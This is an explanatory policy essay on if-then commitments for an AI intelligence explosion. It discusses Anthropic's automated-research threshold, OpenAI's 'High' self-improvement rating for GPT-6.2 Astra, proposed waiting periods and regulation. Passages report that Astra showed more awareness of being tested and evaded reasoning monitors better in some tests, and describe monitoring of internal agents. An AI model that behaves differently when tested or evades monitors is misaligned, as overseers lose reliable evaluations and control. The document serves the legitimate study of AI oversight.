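If that's true, preparation is also useful when no explosion comes. Suppose a slowdown averts no harm in an explosion, as Smith believes, but has a benefit of 5 if progress stays steady, where he thinks it might help. Its expected benefit is then 4 at Erdil's odds and 2.5 at Kokotajlo's. Smith's two points therefore imply that the case for slowing down gets stronger as an explosion becomes *less* likely, though Smith doesn't argue this and hardly anyone else in the dispute does. People who expect steady progress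 can't treat their forecast as a reason to do nothing unless they also think steady progress will be safe.

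## Can rules be written now that take effect when the evidence comes?

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is, but they could still agree today on what should happen if signs of one appear. An if-then commitment is a promise by a company or government to take a stated measure if stated evidence appears. Holden Karnofsky described the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In his main example, if an AI model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer has to ensure consumers can't easily get that help from it, and has to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready.

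Sceptics can accept such a rule without first settling the argument about dates, because they expect to lose little by it. Suppose a pause would mean a loss of 10 units, and would start only if a particular warning sign appeared. Someone who puts the chance of that sign at 20 per cent expects to lose 2 units, and someone who puts it at 50 per cent expects to lose 5.

A promise to act when the evidence comes needs four parts: a threshold, a way to measure whether a company or model has reached it, a response prepared in advance, and someone with the authority to say that it has been reached. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that they had reached a threshold for AI research that they had set for themselves, so there is now some experience of how well these parts work.

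### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for automated research. Under the version in effect since July 2026, the company reaches that threshold if it builds a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the conditions a doubling must meet to count.

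1. Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would make in two at its baseline pace.
2. The baseline takes in both the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help.
3. Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
4. If the trend continues, progress will probably accelerate further.

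Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because research also depends on compute.

In November, alongside its assessment of Anthropic, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which checked the company's August claim that it was still below the threshold. Anthropic changed its position within two weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
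|---|---|
| 26 October | In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that it may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold |
| 6 November | Cotra concludes from METR's main report that Anthropic has crossed it |
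| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.2 and says that it doesn't consider this model to have met the threshold, though it is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

METR's finding about July is weaker than it may sound. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The threshold is an early warning, so a company can cross it before anything dangerous has happened.

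Cotra and the researchers who doubted the July date may have read the numbers the same way. METR's best estimate was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the rule requires a best estimate of at least 2, Anthropic had narrowly missed the threshold. If it requires confidence that the pace has doubled, the company had missed it by a wide margin. But if the rule applies whenever a doubling can't be ruled out, Anthropic had met it. If a commitment gives only the number 2, whoever reads the data has to choose which of these standards to apply.

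Anthropic avoided the problem by relying on the word "expect". In its filing of 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. This makes sense for an early warning, but outsiders can't check it. The filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. Zinner points out that METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't discuss because of Anthropic's redactions.

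The announcement also appeared in an odd place, an amended prospectus. Five days before the filing, according to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood under its policy, but Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face legal penalties, so securities law may have done more than any AI law to get this determination published. Securities law wouldn't do the same for a company that isn't selling shares to the public.

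### What happens once the threshold is met

The first version of the policy, in September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that the company replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", published goals that Anthropic grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that promises by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches is harshly critical of Anthropic but accepts his reasoning, and finds it the most worrying part because it means that even a sincere company will drop a promise once keeping it makes the company fall behind.

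So Anthropic's policy did not require it to slow down when it met its threshold in November. According to Zinner, the policy instead sets out the following plans.

- Anthropic will record all critical AI development activity, and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including the AI systems themselves. It calls this state "eyes on everything".
- It will carry out ambitious security research. Rodriguez describes the aim as making its AI harder to steal.
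- It will assess models' alignment systematically, by examining their inner workings and by trying to provoke bad behaviour.
- Its own testers should get better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined.
- It will report on its progress, and outsiders will review the reports.

The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

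Some of the monitoring existed before the threshold. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a monitoring system checked each of their actions before it took effect. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company analysed more than a billion decisions by these agents that month, and that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards, and staff looked at about 50 high-priority cases a week. Anthropic is therefore monitoring on a large scale, but these figures don't show how many harmful actions the monitors missed, which one would need to know to judge whether the prepared response is good enough.

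On 30 November, Amodei described steps Anthropic had taken on its own. It had postponed the first stage of its next model's training from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, to work on alignment and better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It was holding back the general release of new frontier models until it got better at flagging misuse. It was also waiting 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work.

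The delay can't have been a response to the threshold, because Anthropic announced the delay first. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company told investors on 26 October that it had put off training a new base model "for more than a month", two weeks before it said it had met the threshold. The article also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day training starts. Its author does believe that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

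Even so, the six-week delay is some evidence against the view that Anthropic will never slow down by itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz read the prospectus as committing the company to outside evaluators but not to pacing development alone, and noted its claim that it would lose to rivals if it didn't achieve recursive self-improvement. The delay is a small exception to that position, though Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

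### OpenAI's "High" rating

In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol fell below that level, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports. Astra is the first model with a "High" self-improvement rating that OpenAI has released outside the company.

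The rating comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's policy. In the 2025 version, a model is rated High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, Critical, means fully automated research, indicated either by a superhuman research agent or by new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months running. OpenAI must strengthen security if a model is rated High, and halt further development at Critical until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

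OpenAI released the model on the day it published the rating, at API prices 20 per cent below those of GPT-6 Astra. The company said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet and tightened internal security, against both misuse by people and unauthorised behaviour by the model. A High rating requires such safeguards and security, so the commitment seems to have worked as written.

It is less clear whether the safeguards are strong enough. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for admitting the rating but doubts that its precautions would be enough when they mattered most. The same system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both findings weaken the commitment, because OpenAI uses tests to decide which level a model has reached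 and monitoring to contain it afterwards.

The newsletter post *2027* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cut the time needed to train a small language model by 43 per cent on average, while Sol cut it by 15 per cent. The experiments were short and used only one type of chip, so they don't show how much either model would help with a full-sized training run.

OpenAI's experience with cybersecurity is a better example of a rule written well before the evidence came. The company first published its framework in December 2023, when models were nowhere near the upper levels. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a new model. It treated that uncertainty as reason enough to act and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks. People had argued over the definition of the threshold while little depended on it, and the company had a procedure to follow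 once a model might have reached it.

### A waiting period that needs no trigger

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that the industry should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. In his second essay (30 November), he set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

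The speed limit would extend Anthropic's 14-day rule to everyone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build the next one, and to let a qualified agency lengthen the wait. He compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

Unlike an if-then commitment, this doesn't require anyone to decide that an explosion has started. The wait would always apply, but it would have its largest effect during an explosion. Suppose a company takes 120 days to develop a new model, and each model halves the time needed to develop the next. The table gives the day on which each model becomes available for further research.

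| Wait after each model | First model | Fifth model | Tenth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 233 | 240 |
| 14 days | 134 | 303 | 380 |
| 60 days | 180 | 533 | 840 |
| 90 days | 210 | 683 | 1,140 |

The last five models arrive within about a week without a wait, but take 15 months with a 90-day wait, which gives people three months to study each one. If progress never accelerates, a 14-day wait slows this company by at most 12 per cent, while a 90-day wait makes every 120-day cycle 75 per cent longer.

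The example overstates the effect. A company could continue its research with its previous model during the wait, so it would lose only the extra help from the new one. It might also respond by building fewer models with larger improvements between them, which could make each model harder to test. Someone would also have to define what counts as a new frontier model. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and it isn't obvious whether each would start a new waiting period.

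Amodei exempts safety work from Anthropic's rule. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety work rather than capabilities research. This is a strong objection to a voluntary rule, because better training methods can improve both safety and capabilities. An agency could decide instead, but the rule would then depend on the agency. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, and complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials. He also expects rules for the leading companies to help them keep newcomers out. That seems less of a danger here, since a newcomer would have to wait only after building a model that advanced the frontier.

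A law passed by Congress would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, and two 90-day waits add up to about six months. American companies would keep working during the waits, so the lead would shrink by less than the length of the waits, but a long series of waits would eventually require an agreement with China.

### Which measures need a trigger?

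Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and colleagues published the most complete list of possible measures in September 2026, in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They urge policymakers to prioritize finding out how far companies have automated AI research, developing ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and preparing society for its effects.

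Some of their measures would be useful at any date, and others would be too burdensome without evidence that an explosion was near. Many can be split into one part of each kind.

| Area | Useful at any date | Needs a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Auditors inside companies; reports on automation, the pace of progress, research spending and AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Nothing |
| Safety requirements | Writing concrete requirements | Stopping development or release of systems that fail them |
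| Pace | Agreeing how to measure growth in capabilities | Enforcing a strict limit on it |
| Dangerous experiments | Monitoring them and building the means to shut them down | Shutting one down |
| Security | Designing and building isolated facilities | Moving all AI research into them |
| Other countries | Sharing information on incidents, clarifying how deterrence would apply, developing tools to verify agreements | An agreement to slow progress |
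| Society | Making sure AI follows the law, helping people to detect and contest its misuse, writing emergency plans | Carrying out the emergency plans |

Nearly everything in the right-hand column depends on something to its left. A government can't enforce a limit on progress that it can't measure, and two countries can't make a verified agreement without tools for verifying it. The work on the left also takes a long time, so a government that wants to wait for evidence before imposing limits still has plenty to do while it waits.

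Security rules are the hardest to time. Doing research on computers cut off from the internet would be slower and more expensive, which is a reason to wait for a trigger before requiring it. But if Christiano is right about the danger of theft, a company has to protect its models before the trigger, since nobody can take back stolen weights.

### What companies have to do now

Very little of this is compulsory. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor could still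 find out whether a company was keeping its own if-then commitments, and publicity might put pressure on a company that wasn't.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 is the law that comes closest to enforcing such commitments. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of the catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, which could include use in research. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and the act as passed doesn't require anyone to report how much AI research is automated or how fast progress is.

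New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety frameworks and incident reports. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The accompanying code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider, but signing the code is voluntary, and developers send their reports to the EU's AI Office, not to the public. None of these laws creates a specific duty to publish the indicators that Chan and colleagues want.

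Anthropic has published some of these figures voluntarily. Its automation index has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and 26 per cent of work is at the second-highest level, where Claude "leads". The company also estimated that in one week of July, about 6 per cent of its compute for AI research went to safety work. Business Today reports that Anthropic wants other companies to publish comparable figures, but that there is no standard method for producing them. A law that set a threshold would need a standard method. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the gap between Anthropic's speedup and OpenAI's much smaller one is real.

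Outside evaluators are further along. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that the companies' own AI agents would act against them. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic has since said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers. After Amodei's September essay, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment to embedded evaluators. METR's work on acceleration began well before that commitment, and McCandlish described the two as separate. Access still depends on company policy, so a company could withdraw it when outside checks were most needed.

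### Hidden evidence, changed thresholds and late triggers

Companies seem least willing to share the evidence that a threshold on research speed depends on. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which described the pilot, that apart from the cases it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR in October, but it removed nothing. Both documents were about misbehaving models, whereas Anthropic's heavy redactions came in November, when METR wrote about the speed of research.

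The company's fear of helping rivals is a reason to keep the evidence from the public, but not from an independent body that decides whether a company has met a threshold. Bank examiners see confidential accounts and publish only some of what they find. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk despite the redactions. If an evaluator could also publish a binding yes-or-no decision, outsiders would not need to see every algorithm, but they would have to trust the evaluator. METR now requires anyone who gets a job offer from a company it is assessing to withdraw from the assessment. It has acknowledged that some staff have strong social ties to people at these companies, which a rule can't easily remove.

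Companies can also change the threshold. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated its definition for automated research since its February report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company replaced simpler statements with more detailed ones. The 2025 version compared progress with the average pace between early 2018 and early 2024. The new baseline includes the fastest pace Anthropic has sustained without much help from AI, which is probably harder to double. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since a more detailed definition leaves less room for argument later. But it made the change shortly before it reached the threshold, and nobody outside the company could have stopped it.

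Measurements change too, sometimes because they stop working. In February, Anthropic's models were doing so well on most of its autonomy tests that the company could learn little from the results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company had based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff. A rule tied permanently to one test would have been useless by then, but if a rule let the company choose a new test, it could choose a convenient one. Requiring an outside body to approve changes to the test or the threshold would help, as would a notice period before a company could loosen either.

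The most serious problem is that the trigger may come too late. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence about acceleration comes from "lagging indicators", and that it has limited ability to measure how fast its capabilities are advancing, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns of 'catastrophic threat to humanity'*. A benchmark score reflects research that has already happened. If the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, the company took nearly four months to say so. At twice the old pace, that delay covers almost eight months of progress at the old rate. At OpenAI's Critical level, where progress is five times as fast as in 2024, 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate would happen during three months of confirmation.

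A company can trigger its rules earlier by lowering the threshold, relying on forecasts as Anthropic did, or acting whenever it can't rule out the danger, as OpenAI did with cybersecurity. These approaches produce more false alarms, and how much that matters depends on the response. An unnecessary audit costs little, so audits could start at a speedup of 1.3, where the evidence is still weak. A waiting period could follow at 1.5, and a pause only at a higher level. Under this schedule, METR's best estimate of 1.9 would already have triggered the audit and the waiting period, without anyone having to agree on whether Anthropic's progress had doubled.
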